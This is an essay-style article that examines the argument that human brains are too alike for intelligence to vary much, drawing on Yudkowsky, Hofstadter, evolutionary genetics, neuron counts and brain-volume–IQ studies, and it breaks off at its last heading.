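# Small neurobiological differences between humans as an argument for a narrow cognitive range

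## The argument that human brains are too alike for intelligence to vary much

Except in people with rare disorders, human brains have the same large parts in the same places. They differ mainly in size, number of cells, and fine details of wiring and chemistry. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this likeness that human intelligence covers only a narrow range. They argue that the gap between the least and most able person seems wide to people but is small compared with the range of all animal minds and possible machine minds. The best-known version of this narrow-range argument comes from the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. The essay is now on the site Read the Sequences.

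### A line with Einstein near the left

Yudkowsky starts from a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks in daily life, where people deal only with people. He replaces it with a longer line on which mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and which runs on to the right towards minds such as a "Jupiter Brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. His reason is that both men have a prefrontal cortex (the region behind the forehead that supports planning), a hippocampus (which supports memory) and a cerebellum (which coordinates movement). He likens any genetic differences between them to "engine tweaks", and thinks the village idiot's brain differs far more in design from a chimp's than from Einstein's. He adds that a chimp could not tell the two men apart. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*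 (2014) brought the picture to a wider audience. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes the book's description of the two men as "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general".

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had already objected in 2006 at the Singularity Summit, a Stanford conference on the prospect of machines that surpass human minds. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hofstadter looked at the diagram and said that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky reports no argument for this and attributes the disagreement to a "cultural gap", since he had grown up on science fiction full of planet-sized minds. He concedes that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post by someone in the audience, covers Hofstadter's talk without mentioning the exchange.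 Hofstadter's plea for more rigorous discussion impressed that writer.

Hofstadter's view of machines has since changed a great deal. In 2023 he told Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast, that something far more intelligent than people might soon become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. That view concerns how far the scale of intelligence extends beyond Einstein, and someone could hold it and still put Einstein a long way from the village idiot. Any gap between humans is small compared with the distance to a planet-sized computer, so calling it small on that basis is almost uninformative. The claim is more informative when it compares the human gap with the distance from a mouse or a chimp up to the village idiot.

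When the essay first appeared, on the blog Overcoming Bias, a reader named Anna Salamon pointed out that the line could measure either how much work it takes to design a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. The distance from chimp to human is obviously much larger than the distance between two humans on the design scale, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve, but this is less obvious on the accomplishment scale. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two graphs would differ very much. He replied that anyone can produce a huge gap by counting something like the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. Accomplishments also depend on circumstances, he said, since a cloned Einstein locked in an asylum would look far less intelligent than one with a desk and a postal address, so he wanted to measure whatever generates the accomplishments.

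That seems reasonable to want, but it leaves the line without a unit. Another commenter asked whether Einstein was 20 per cent, three times or ten times smarter than him, and observed that each answer is correct on some scale.

### The argument in steps

Stating the argument exactly requires four terms. A *hardware difference* is a physical difference between brains, such as one having a tenth more neurons (nerve cells) than another. *Design distance* is how much of one brain's plan would have to change to produce another's. Two cars of the same model with differently tuned engines are closer in design than a car and a helicopter. The *performance range* is the gap between what the least and most able people can do, such as the gap between a beginner at chess and the world champion. *Development effort* is the work of getting machines from one level of ability to another, such as the years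 programmers spent getting from beginner's chess to champion's chess. The contrast between performance and development effort comes from *The range of human intelligence*, an AI Impacts page by the AI researcher Katja Grace.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Human brains share one design.
2. The hardware differences between them are small.
3. So the performance range is small on an absolute scale, one that takes in animals and possible machines.
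4. So a machine that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top.

The claim that humans share a brain design is the safest part of the argument, and Yudkowsky supports it separately with an argument from the genetics of sexual reproduction. But a list of parts is a crude test of how far apart two designs are. One reader at Overcoming Bias remarked that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the essay's own test would put Einstein beside the mouse. A finer test would have to compare sizes, cell numbers and connections, and someone would have to decide which of those matter. Yudkowsky later relied more on history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he wrote that "essentially constant human brain architectures", of about 1,250 cubic centimetres, have carried out all the technological progress on record. This supports the shared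 design, but it fits poorly with the inference to a small performance range, because what people could do with those brains changed enormously.

Getting from similar brains to similar performance requires a proportionality premise, that small hardware differences produce only small differences in performance. Runners offer a test of this premise because their bodies are nearly identical in design. AI Impacts puts the fastest at about twice the speed of mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times over a mile, though it isn't obvious whether a factor of four is large. The gaps can be wider in intellectual work. Grace cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. She also cites a round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of the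 entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. She concludes that the human range is substantial relative to the space below it, but allows that learning and non-cognitive skills may account for much of these gaps. The Putnam result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a zero mainly shows that the questions were hard, and most people would score zero on any test drawn from the very top of human ability.

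People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about how to compare them. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* uses the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human when measured as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but less than half as large when measured as a difference (2 units against 5). Alexander admits that he does not know which measure to use, and the biology gives no reason to prefer either.

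The argument that machines will cross the human range quickly because it is small also assumes that each equal gain in performance takes the machines' builders roughly equal work. This assumption, the effort premise, could easily be false. Taking a tenth of a second off a sprinter's best time, for example, is much harder near the world record than for a beginner.

The argument can also be made from design alone, without reference to performance. If only small differences in the brain separate Einstein from the village idiot, an engineer would need to make only small changes to close the same gap in a machine. This version relies on another form of the effort premise, that small changes to a design are easy to find. But a wrong lock combination may differ from the right one by a single digit, and finding the right one can still take hours. A machine's design may also be so unlike the brain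 that the differences between human brains have no counterpart in it.

If Hofstadter was right about where Einstein belongs and Yudkowsky was right about the hardware, then small changes in design produce large gains in ability, and a machine might cross a wide range in a short time. Alexander, who comes close to this position, imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimp would need about 45 more to reach Einstein (he rounds to fifty), so most of the history of AI would take place inside the human range. But he adds that if evolution crossed such a wide range so fast, intelligence may be easy to scale up once somebody has it, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. The width of the performance range alone therefore does not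 determine how fast AI will progress.

### Scores, ranks and ratios

IQ scores can't show how wide the range of human performance is, because of how testers construct the scale. Testers first count a person's right answers to get a raw score. They then compare it with the scores of a large sample of people of the same age, and convert it so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, so about two thirds of IQs lie between 85 and 115. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two SDs above the average and scores higher than roughly 98 people in 100.

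A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations (SDs) above the average and outranks about 98 in 100 people, but the score does not measure how much more intelligent that person is in absolute terms. The IQ scale has no true zero, a score that stands for a complete absence of intelligence, so ratios between scores have no meaning. An IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, just as 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. Height does have a true zero. If men average 175 cm with an SD of 7 cm, a man of 189 cm has the same rank in height as the person with an IQ of 130 has in intelligence, and he is 8 per cent taller than the average man. There is no equivalent percentage for the IQ score. IQ scores are therefore compatible with two different views of intelligence. Yudkowsky in effect claims that it resembles height, where a high rank rests on a slight absolute advantage. Hofstadter could answer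 that it resembles wealth, where the same rank may mean having many times the average.

Rank can also make absolute gaps look bigger than they are. In the Overcoming Bias discussion, Yudkowsky imagined a virus that kills enough people with high IQs to shift the whole curve down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, because people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's would grow up as the bright children and get the training. He did not show that they would do equally good physics. But it is plausible that schools and employers sort people by rank and then train them separately, so that a modest initial difference could grow into the difference between a physicist and a janitor.

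People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at pattern puzzles. Statisticians extract a common factor, called *g*, from these positive correlations. Because *g* summarises how people differ from one another, it shares the limits of IQ. It has no zero, and it is unclear what a mouse's *g* would be.

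A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures go together. Its square gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in one measure that the other predicts. If a brain measurement correlated with IQ at 0.3, it would explain 0.3² = 0.09, or 9 per cent, of the variance in IQ. Even so, people one SD above the average on that measurement would have IQs averaging 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points above 100.

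Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. If a gardener sows mixed seed under identical conditions, genes account for all the differences in the plants' height, and heritability is 100 per cent. If the same seed is sown in patchy soil, heritability is lower. Either percentage is possible whether the plants differ by a millimetre or by a metre, so even a very high heritability of IQ would not show how wide the human range is in absolute terms.

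### Other readings of the same facts

Even if human brains are much alike, the gaps in ability between people could have several explanations. Lower scores may come from damage to a shared design, as Grace suggests, in which case the gaps show how much harm the damage does, not how hard the design is to improve. Small physical differences may have large effects on ability. Or the gaps may come entirely from schooling, practice and learned methods of reasoning, rather than from hardware.

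These readings can both be true, of different people or of the same person. A commenter at Overcoming Bias combined the effects of learning and basic ability. Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native language without instruction, understand other people's motives and have a working grasp of how objects move. They differ in deliberate reasoning, where years of practice with methods their culture developed can turn a moderate difference in *g* into a much larger difference in performance. On this account, each diagram is right for a different set of abilities.

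How widely human intelligence varies matters to people who forecast AI because it affects how much warning anyone will get. Alexander illustrates this with two timetables. In one, AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. In the other, it reaches the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. The first leaves ten years to study machines of roughly human ability and correct their faults, while the second leaves one day. Grace replies that in chess and Go, AI took decades to cross the human range.

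## Why sexual reproduction keeps complex brain design the same in everyone

Yudkowsky's argument from the genetics of sex supports a shared brain design better than his list of parts does. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides had worked out the argument in detail eighteen years before his essay, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They helped to found evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a set of mechanisms that natural selection built. They wanted to know how humans could share a common nature when each person has a unique combination of genes.

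### From working parts to shared genes

Anything complicated takes many genes to build. Tooby and Cosmides point to the female reproductive system, whose womb, milk glands and hormone receptors develop only when thousands of genes act in coordination. They expect mental mechanisms, such as whatever lets a child learn a language, to be intricate too, with many processing steps that depend on one another and so have to fit together. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, compare the problem to building a car engine from a mixture of Honda and Toyota parts.

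Sexual reproduction mixes genes in each generation. A person has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and only one of the two, picked at random, goes into each egg or sperm cell. As these cells form, paired chromosomes also swap stretches, a process called recombination, so even genes that start out on the same chromosome get separated over the generations. If one parent's language mechanism depended on one set of a hundred genes and the other parent's on a different set, their child would get about half of each and might not be able to learn a language at all.

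Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the genes for a complex mechanism can work together reliably only if practically everyone has all of them. Such a mechanism can still evolve if it does so in small steps. A new variant of a gene may improve a mechanism that everyone already has, and so spread until it is nearly universal. A further variant that depends on the first can then work reliably, because nearly everyone who inherits it also has the first.

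### The arithmetic of reshuffling

Because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, a gamete is unlikely to carry all the variants a complex mechanism needs until those variants are very common. If a mechanism needs particular variants at ten independent places in the genome, and each variant has a frequency of 0.5, the chance that a gamete carries all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If each variant has a frequency of 0.9 but the mechanism needs 50 of them, the chance is still only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

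A person grows from two gametes, so the share of people with a complete mechanism depends on whether the mechanism needs one copy of each variant or two.

| Variants needed | Gametes that carry all of them | People with at least one copy of each | People with two copies of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, each at frequency 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 5.6% | about 1 in a million |
| 50, each at frequency 0.9 | 0.5% | 60% | about 1 in 38,000 |

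Many genes work adequately with a single good copy, so the 60 per cent figure is a reason not to rely too heavily on the figures for gametes. But fifty genes is a small number for a complex organ. With 1,000 genes, and each variant still at a frequency of 0.9, only about one person in 23,000 would have at least one copy of every variant. Those who did would usually fail to pass on the full set. A parent with a single copy of each of just ten variants has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten to a given child.

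These calculations assume that the variants are inherited independently, so that a gamete with one variant is no more likely than any other gamete to have the next. This assumption fails for neighbouring genes, which are usually inherited together. If all ten variants sat side by side on one chromosome, the same parent would pass on the whole set about half the time. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a few cooperating genes may stay together for a while, but they knew of no evidence that a block of a hundred had ever done so in humans.

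The calculation also assumes that the mechanism fails if any variant is missing, which isn't true of many genes. If each missing variant only made the mechanism work slightly less well, then with 50 places and each good variant at a frequency of 0.9, the average gamete would carry 45 of the good variants, and about three quarters of gametes would carry between 43 and 47. Nearly everyone would have a working mechanism, but some people's would work better than others'. Recombination doesn't remove this kind of variation. The argument therefore covers only the parts that a brain can't do without, and the differences that set Einstein apart may lie in other parts.

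### What can still differ between people

Tooby and Cosmides expect people to differ in the settings of the mechanisms they share. Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity. Similarly, everyone may have the same mechanisms for anger, with genes giving people with a "shorter fuse" a lower threshold. They list talents, verbal skills and memory for different kinds of things among the features that vary in this way, and these cover a good part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

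It follows from their view that the presence of a prefrontal cortex, one of the parts on Yudkowsky's list, has a heritability of zero. Genes build it, but everyone has one, so its presence doesn't vary with genetic differences between people. Its size can vary, as the size of the whole brain does, and that variation can be heritable.

Some of the remaining variation is noise. Mutation keeps adding slightly harmful variants while selection removes them, so everyone carries some. Tooby and Cosmides compare the result to taking identical people and making 10,000 microscopic lesions, plus a few larger ones, at random places in each brain. The width of the human range depends on how much these lesions would reduce ability, which Tooby and Cosmides don't estimate.

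Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of the remaining genetic variation to parasites. Germs go through a vast number of generations within one host's lifetime and adapt to whatever proteins are common among their hosts, so a person with rare proteins is safer. Selection therefore keeps many versions of the same protein in the population. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses built to the same floor plan in wood, brick and stone, where termites that have eaten the wooden house can't move on to the others. Small differences in how brains work would be a side effect of this defence. This explanation was fairly new in 1990, but the argument from recombination would hold without it.

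A species can also contain more than one complete design if everyone inherits the instructions for all of them. Men, for example, carry the genes for building a womb, but that programme stays switched off as they develop. The switch is a gene on the Y chromosome in humans and the incubation temperature of the eggs in alligators.

### Could a switch make a different kind of mind?

The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, thinks inherited alternatives are a bigger problem for the argument than Tooby and Cosmides allow. Following the biologist David Sloan Wilson, he objects that if the argument were sound, no sexually reproducing species could contain several genetically different forms, but many do. His example is a marine isopod, a small crustacean whose males come in three sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges. Small males sneak past them, and medium males get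 in by imitating the courtship display of females. All three types reproduce equally well, and biologists have identified the genes responsible for the differences.

Put that strongly, the objection does not refute the 1990 paper, which explicitly allows a single gene to switch between programmes that every animal carries. The paper excludes only forms that differ in a whole suite of genes, and Buller does not report how many genes differ between the isopod forms.

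One gene on the Y chromosome, SRY, is enough to send development down the male path, so a tiny genetic difference can produce a large and well-organised difference in bodies. Other genes might act as similar switches for minds. Tooby and Cosmides expect such switches to be rare, because an animal that adjusts to its circumstances will usually do better than one whose genes fix its strategy at conception, but they concede that they can't rule them out.

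Even so, a switch can only turn on a programme that selection has already built. A rare switch could explain Einstein's physics only if whatever it turned on had benefited earlier people for long enough for selection to shape many genes for the task, and Buller doesn't identify any such programme. A single mutation could still improve Einstein's brain without a hidden programme, but that would be a change to the common design of the sort that Tooby and Cosmides already accept.

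### The ruff and its block of linked genes

The ruff, a wading bird, is a harder case because many of its genes are inherited together. Most male ruffs are "independents", which have showy plumage and compete aggressively for small display courts. "Satellites" have pale plumes, display submissively beside an independent, and mate when he is distracted. "Faeders" are small and plain, and they mimic females to get close to them. In *A supergene determines highly divergent male reproductive morphs in the ruff*, Küpper, Stocks and colleagues (2015) traced the satellites and faeders to an inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome. An inverted stretch can rarely swap pieces with a normal one, so its genes are inherited as a unit, called a supergene.

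The ruff, a bird, has a supergene that contains about 100 genes and arose about 3.8 million years ago. Tooby and Cosmides had said that in humans nobody had observed, or should expect, even 20 cooperating genes linked in this way. The ruff does not refute their claim about humans, but it shows that evolution can sometimes overcome the reshuffling of genes.

It is less clear how many of those hundred genes make the males different. Independents have a lot of testosterone in their blood, while satellites and faeders have little testosterone and a lot of androstenedione, a weaker hormone. *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, 2025) links this difference to one gene in the block, HSD17B2, whose enzyme turns testosterone into androstenedione. The gene is more active in the blood and several brain areas of satellites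 and faeders, and their versions of the enzyme also work faster. In laboratory assays, the faeder version was more than three times as efficient as the independent one, and changing a single amino acid in the independent version doubled its efficiency.

So part of what looks like a separate design comes from speeding up one chemical reaction in a bird otherwise built like its rivals, which is close to what Tooby and Cosmides would predict. But the hormone result doesn't explain the differences in plumage and size. In faeders, 87 of the 97 genes measured in the block also differed in activity between the normal and inverted chromosomes, so the supergene may do much more than adjust testosterone.

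Linking genes in this way has drawbacks. Ruffs with two inverted copies die, so every satellite and faeder carries one normal copy. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, a study of captive ruffs, found that faeder females lay less, produce smaller eggs and lose more of their young than independent females. The researchers inferred that faeder males most likely make up for this by breeding more successfully than the average male.

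Faeders thus survive through selection that maintains variation. Tooby and Cosmides assume that selection normally removes variation, because the better variant spreads until the worse one is gone, but they also discuss exceptions. If birds hunt for whichever colour of moth is more common, the rarer colour has the advantage and neither disappears. Something similar could preserve different temperaments or talents in people. But selection that keeps two variants of one gene in circulation does not keep variants of a hundred genes in the right combinations. That also requires a switch or a linked block of genes. A human supergene with a large effect on intelligence would show up as one stretch of chromosome that differs between more able and less able people, but geneticists have instead found a great many places in the genome with tiny effects.

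### A shared design leaves performance open

These objections undermine the step from a shared design to nearly equal brains, though they give little reason to think that Einstein had a different kind of brain. Buller points out that uniformity at a coarse scale does not guarantee uniformity at finer ones, so two people with all the same regions may differ in the circuits inside them. He also argues that the young brain grows far more connections than it keeps, and that experience largely determines which ones survive. If so, even people with identical genes could have differently wired brains as adults.

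He also objects to treating differences of degree as unimportant. He argues that the two sexes themselves arose from a difference of degree. Ancestral sex cells varied in size, and selection favoured the largest, which stored more nutrients, and the smallest, which moved more easily, over those in between. The large cells evolved into eggs and the small ones into sperm.

In their 1992 chapter, Tooby and Cosmides describe the effects of human genetic variation as architecturally minor and also as "functionally superficial". The argument from recombination supports the claim about architecture but not the one about function. Their own 1990 classification calls variation superficial when it makes no difference to how something works, like the colour of a car's radiator hose. It puts small changes that make a part work better or worse in a separate category, and recombination allows both kinds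 of variation.

Suppose two people have the same mechanism for holding items in mind while working on a problem, but one can hold four items and the other six. This is a difference in setting, and both settings could be common in every generation without genetic reshuffling causing any harm. The person who can hold six might solve slightly more problems, or might solve whole classes of problems that the other can't. Which happens depends on what the problems require, not on the genetics of sexual reproduction.

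## How much neuron counts and brain volume differ, and how well they predict IQ

The second step of the narrow-range argument is that the hardware differences between people are small. Anatomists can measure such differences, most obviously in neuron count and brain volume.

### Neurons in 94 Danish brains

Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, estimated the number of neurons in the neocortex of 94 Danes who had died between the ages of about 20 and 90. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which carries out most of the processing for reasoning and language. The brains were a consecutive series from the general population, so nobody had selected them for being unusual.

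The researchers used stereology, which estimates a total from samples, because 20 billion cells are too many to count one at a time. They cut a brain into parallel slabs, measured the area of neocortex on each cut face, and multiplied by the thickness of the slabs to get a volume. They then took small samples of tissue, counted the neurons inside tiny boxes of known size under a microscope to get the number per cubic centimetre, and multiplied this density by the volume to get the total. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports that the men's frontal lobes had 213 cubic centimetres of neocortex with 36.7 million neurons per cubic centimetre, or 7.8 billion neurons in total.

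Neurons vary in size and shape, and a thin slice of tissue is more likely to pass through a large one than a small one. Older methods counted the cell outlines on such slices and assumed that all neurons had the same size and shape, so their totals were wrong. Counting within a three-dimensional box avoids this problem because researchers count each neuron only once, at the level where it comes into focus.

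Women averaged 19 billion neocortical neurons and men 23 billion, a difference of 16 per cent. Individuals ranged from 14.7 billion to 32.0 billion, a roughly 2.2-fold difference. This range gives only a rough estimate of the SD because it depends heavily on two extreme people. In a sample of 94 from a bell curve, the highest and lowest values usually lie about five SDs apart, which suggests an SD of about 3.5 billion, or a sixth of the average.

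Some of that spread comes from aging and counting errors rather than lasting differences between people of the same sex. People lose about a tenth of these neurons over adult life, or roughly one a second, so counts vary with age in a sample that runs from 20 to 90. Body size had no independent effect.

Other researchers have found a similar spread around very different averages. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three counts of neurons in the cerebral cortex, including the Danish one, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The average person can't differ that much between samples, so much of the disagreement must come from the methods. Within each sample, the highest count was 2 to 2.5 times the lowest, and this agreement makes the ratio more believable than any of the totals. The review also says that none of the three counts showed a difference between the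 sexes, but Pakkenberg and Gundersen did report one in theirs.

### Where the 86 billion comes from

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 paper by Azevedo and colleagues. It covers the whole brain, and only about a fifth of those neurons are in the cerebral cortex. Azevedo's team dissolved the tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained a protein found in neurons, and counted the stained nuclei in samples.

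They did this with four brains, all from men, aged 50 to 71. The Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely objects to the weight that later writers have put on so few. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, a comment in the journal *Brain*, worked back from the published average, SD and range to the four counts, which were 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual margin of error for an average:

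86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / √4, or about 73 to 99 billion.

The 8.1 is the standard deviation of the four neuron counts, in billions, and the 3.18 is the multiplier statisticians use for a sample of four. With a hundred brains, the multiplier would be about 2 and the divisor would be 10 instead of 2.

A second group used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion that barely touches the men's. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against 1,291, and Goriely calculates that scaling the women's average in proportion to brain weight would raise it to 78.6 billion. But he points out that weight did not predict neuron number among the women themselves. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion.

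Walløe and colleagues cite a stereological count of 19 men that found 109 billion granule cells, a small type of neuron, in the cerebellum alone. That is more than Azevedo's figure for the whole brain, which makes the total seem even less certain. The 94 Danish brains are much better evidence of how much people differ than the 86 billion figure, because nine brains from two groups that disagree can't establish a spread.

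### Volume and test scores

Researchers can count neurons only in dead brains, but they can measure a living brain's volume in minutes with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Nearly everything they know about brain size and intelligence therefore concerns volume.

In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) analysed brain scans of about 20,000 volunteers aged 44 to 81 from a large British health study, excluding people who reported neurological disease. The average volume of grey and white matter was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with an SD of 111, or 9.5 per cent of the average. If volumes follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of people lie between 946 and 1,390 cubic centimetres, and someone at the top of that range has about one and a half times the brain volume of someone at the bottom.

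Early results suggested that brain volume mattered a good deal for intelligence. In 1991 Willerman and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.51 with IQ in 20 men, which would explain about a quarter of the variance. Later, larger studies found weaker correlations. In 2005 McDaniel published the first meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.33. Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 in 2015, using a much larger pool that included patients. Gignac and Bates then reanalysed some of the healthy adults from that pool, found 0.31, and argued that the true value for the best intelligence tests was about 0.40.

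Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, tested how much these choices matter by running the analysis in every way they considered reasonable. The 432 versions differed in whether they included adults, children or both, healthy people, patients or both, and better or worse tests, and in the statistical method used to combine the results. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was positive in all of them and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with three quarters of the estimates no higher than 0.26.

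| Study | People | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Pietschnig's 2015 meta-analysis | about 8,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Gignac and Bates | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Nave and colleagues, UK Biobank | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Cox and colleagues, UK Biobank | 18,426 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022, healthy people | 23,403 | 0.24 | 6% |

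The results in the six rows are not all independent, because the 2022 analysis includes the studies from the earlier meta-analyses and some of the UK Biobank volunteers.

The two UK Biobank figures differ mainly because of the tests. Nave and colleagues used a single test, in which people answered up to 13 questions in two minutes. Cox and colleagues had four tests for many of the volunteers and estimated *g*, which removes much of the noise in any one score. Better tests also gave higher correlations in the meta-analysis. In healthy people, the correlation was 0.31 for the tests that Pietschnig and colleagues rated excellent measures of *g* and 0.19 for those they rated good. Many samples also contain too narrow a range of people, such as university students, which lowers the correlation. Correcting for this raised the average correlation in healthy people from 0.24 to 0.29.

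But there are also reasons to think the published figures are too high. Researchers are more likely to publish a strong correlation than a weak one, and several of the statistical checks for this bias lowered the estimate to about 0.20. The correlations have also declined over the years. About 0.25 seems a fair working figure, and *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) uses the same one. Even the highest of the 432 estimates would leave 86 per cent of the variance unexplained.

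With a correlation of 0.25 between brain volume and IQ, someone whose brain is one SD (about 111 cubic centimetres) larger than average has a predicted IQ of about 104 (100 + 0.25 × 15). Among people with brains of that size, the SD of IQ would still be 14.5 points, compared with 15 in the whole population, so about two thirds of them would score between 89 and 118. If you picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain had the higher IQ, you would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

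The IQ difference that a difference in brain volume predicts depends on the correlation, which is easily confused with the variance explained. Pietschnig and colleagues find a correlation of 0.24, so one extra SD of volume predicts 3.6 more IQ points. They also write that if volume explains 6 per cent of the variance, it accounts for 0.9 of the points between two people who are 10 IQ points apart. They appear to have taken 6 per cent of the 15-point SD. Taking 6 per cent of 10 would give 0.6, but neither figure is the IQ difference that a larger brain predicts.

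### Does a larger brain raise IQ?

Brain volume and IQ could be correlated even if volume had no effect on intelligence. A badly fed child may grow a smaller brain and also score lower on tests, perhaps because hunger makes it hard to concentrate. Other advantages that some families have and others lack could also produce a correlation.

Siblings mostly grow up with the same diet and in the same neighbourhood, so comparing them removes much of this problem. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (2000) compared 36 pairs and found that the sibling with the larger brain did not tend to have the higher score. But 36 pairs are too few to settle the question. If the true correlation between siblings' differences in brain size and in score were 0.19, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in five.

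*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, the within-family correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.18. Among 2,698 people in a Minnesota study of twins and families, it was 0.19, with head circumference used as a proxy for volume. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, which raises them. They are still somewhat lower than the correlations among unrelated people, so family circumstances may account for part of those correlations. At a correlation of 0.18, an extra SD of volume predicts just under 3 more IQ points.

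The sibling result also makes it unlikely that marriage patterns explain the correlation. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, their children would inherit genes for both, and the two traits would be correlated in the population even if they were otherwise unrelated. But siblings inherit different mixes of their parents' genes, so a child who inherited the genes for a large head would be no more likely than their siblings to inherit the genes for intelligence.

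Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain volume and IQ, for example if one of them was seriously ill as a baby. Genetic data help rule this out, since an illness doesn't change a child's genes. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of places in the genome for a correlation with a trait. If brain volume affects intelligence, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ a little. A variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, such as by changing how the connections between neurons adapt.

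*Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes shared with intelligence* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) reports a search for genetic variants associated with brain volume in data from 47,316 people. According to Lee and Morris, the 24 variants most strongly associated with volume all affected IQ in the same direction as volume, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of 243 variants associated with IQ, only 151, or 62 per cent, affected volume in the same direction as IQ, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. We would expect this pattern if brain volume affects intelligence.

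Lee and Morris conclude that the link is "probably causal", though their judgment is not fully independent, because Lee also led the large sibling study. They add that the pattern weakened when bigger studies found more variants for brain size. They favor the explanation that total volume is a proxy for something else that affects intelligence, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

Two studies used a related method, Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length, associates with intelligence* (2021) reports higher test scores in people with variants for a large head in infancy. Variants for birth weight and length showed no such effect, which counts against the idea that well-nourished babies develop larger bodies, larger brains and greater abilities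 together. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* (2023), however, reports an effect in the opposite direction, from cognitive ability to the volume inside the skull, starting early in childhood. But some variants for ability may work by enlarging the brain, which would make ability look like the cause of brain size even if it were the result.

The difference in brain volume between the sexes is the hardest fact to explain if volume matters in itself. Cox and colleagues found that men's brains are larger than women's by an average of 1.41 SDs, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. At a correlation of 0.25 between volume and IQ, that difference should put men about 5 IQ points ahead. Higher neuron density in women doesn't appear to compensate, because the Danish researchers found the same density in both sexes. *Genetic variation,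 brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections do.

Volume may still matter within each sex. Cox and colleagues found that it correlated with *g* about equally in women and men, although *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports a stronger correlation for women in some samples. But if women have much smaller brains on average and don't score lower, a few extra cubic centimetres can't correspond to a fixed number of IQ points.

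### Whether the differences are small

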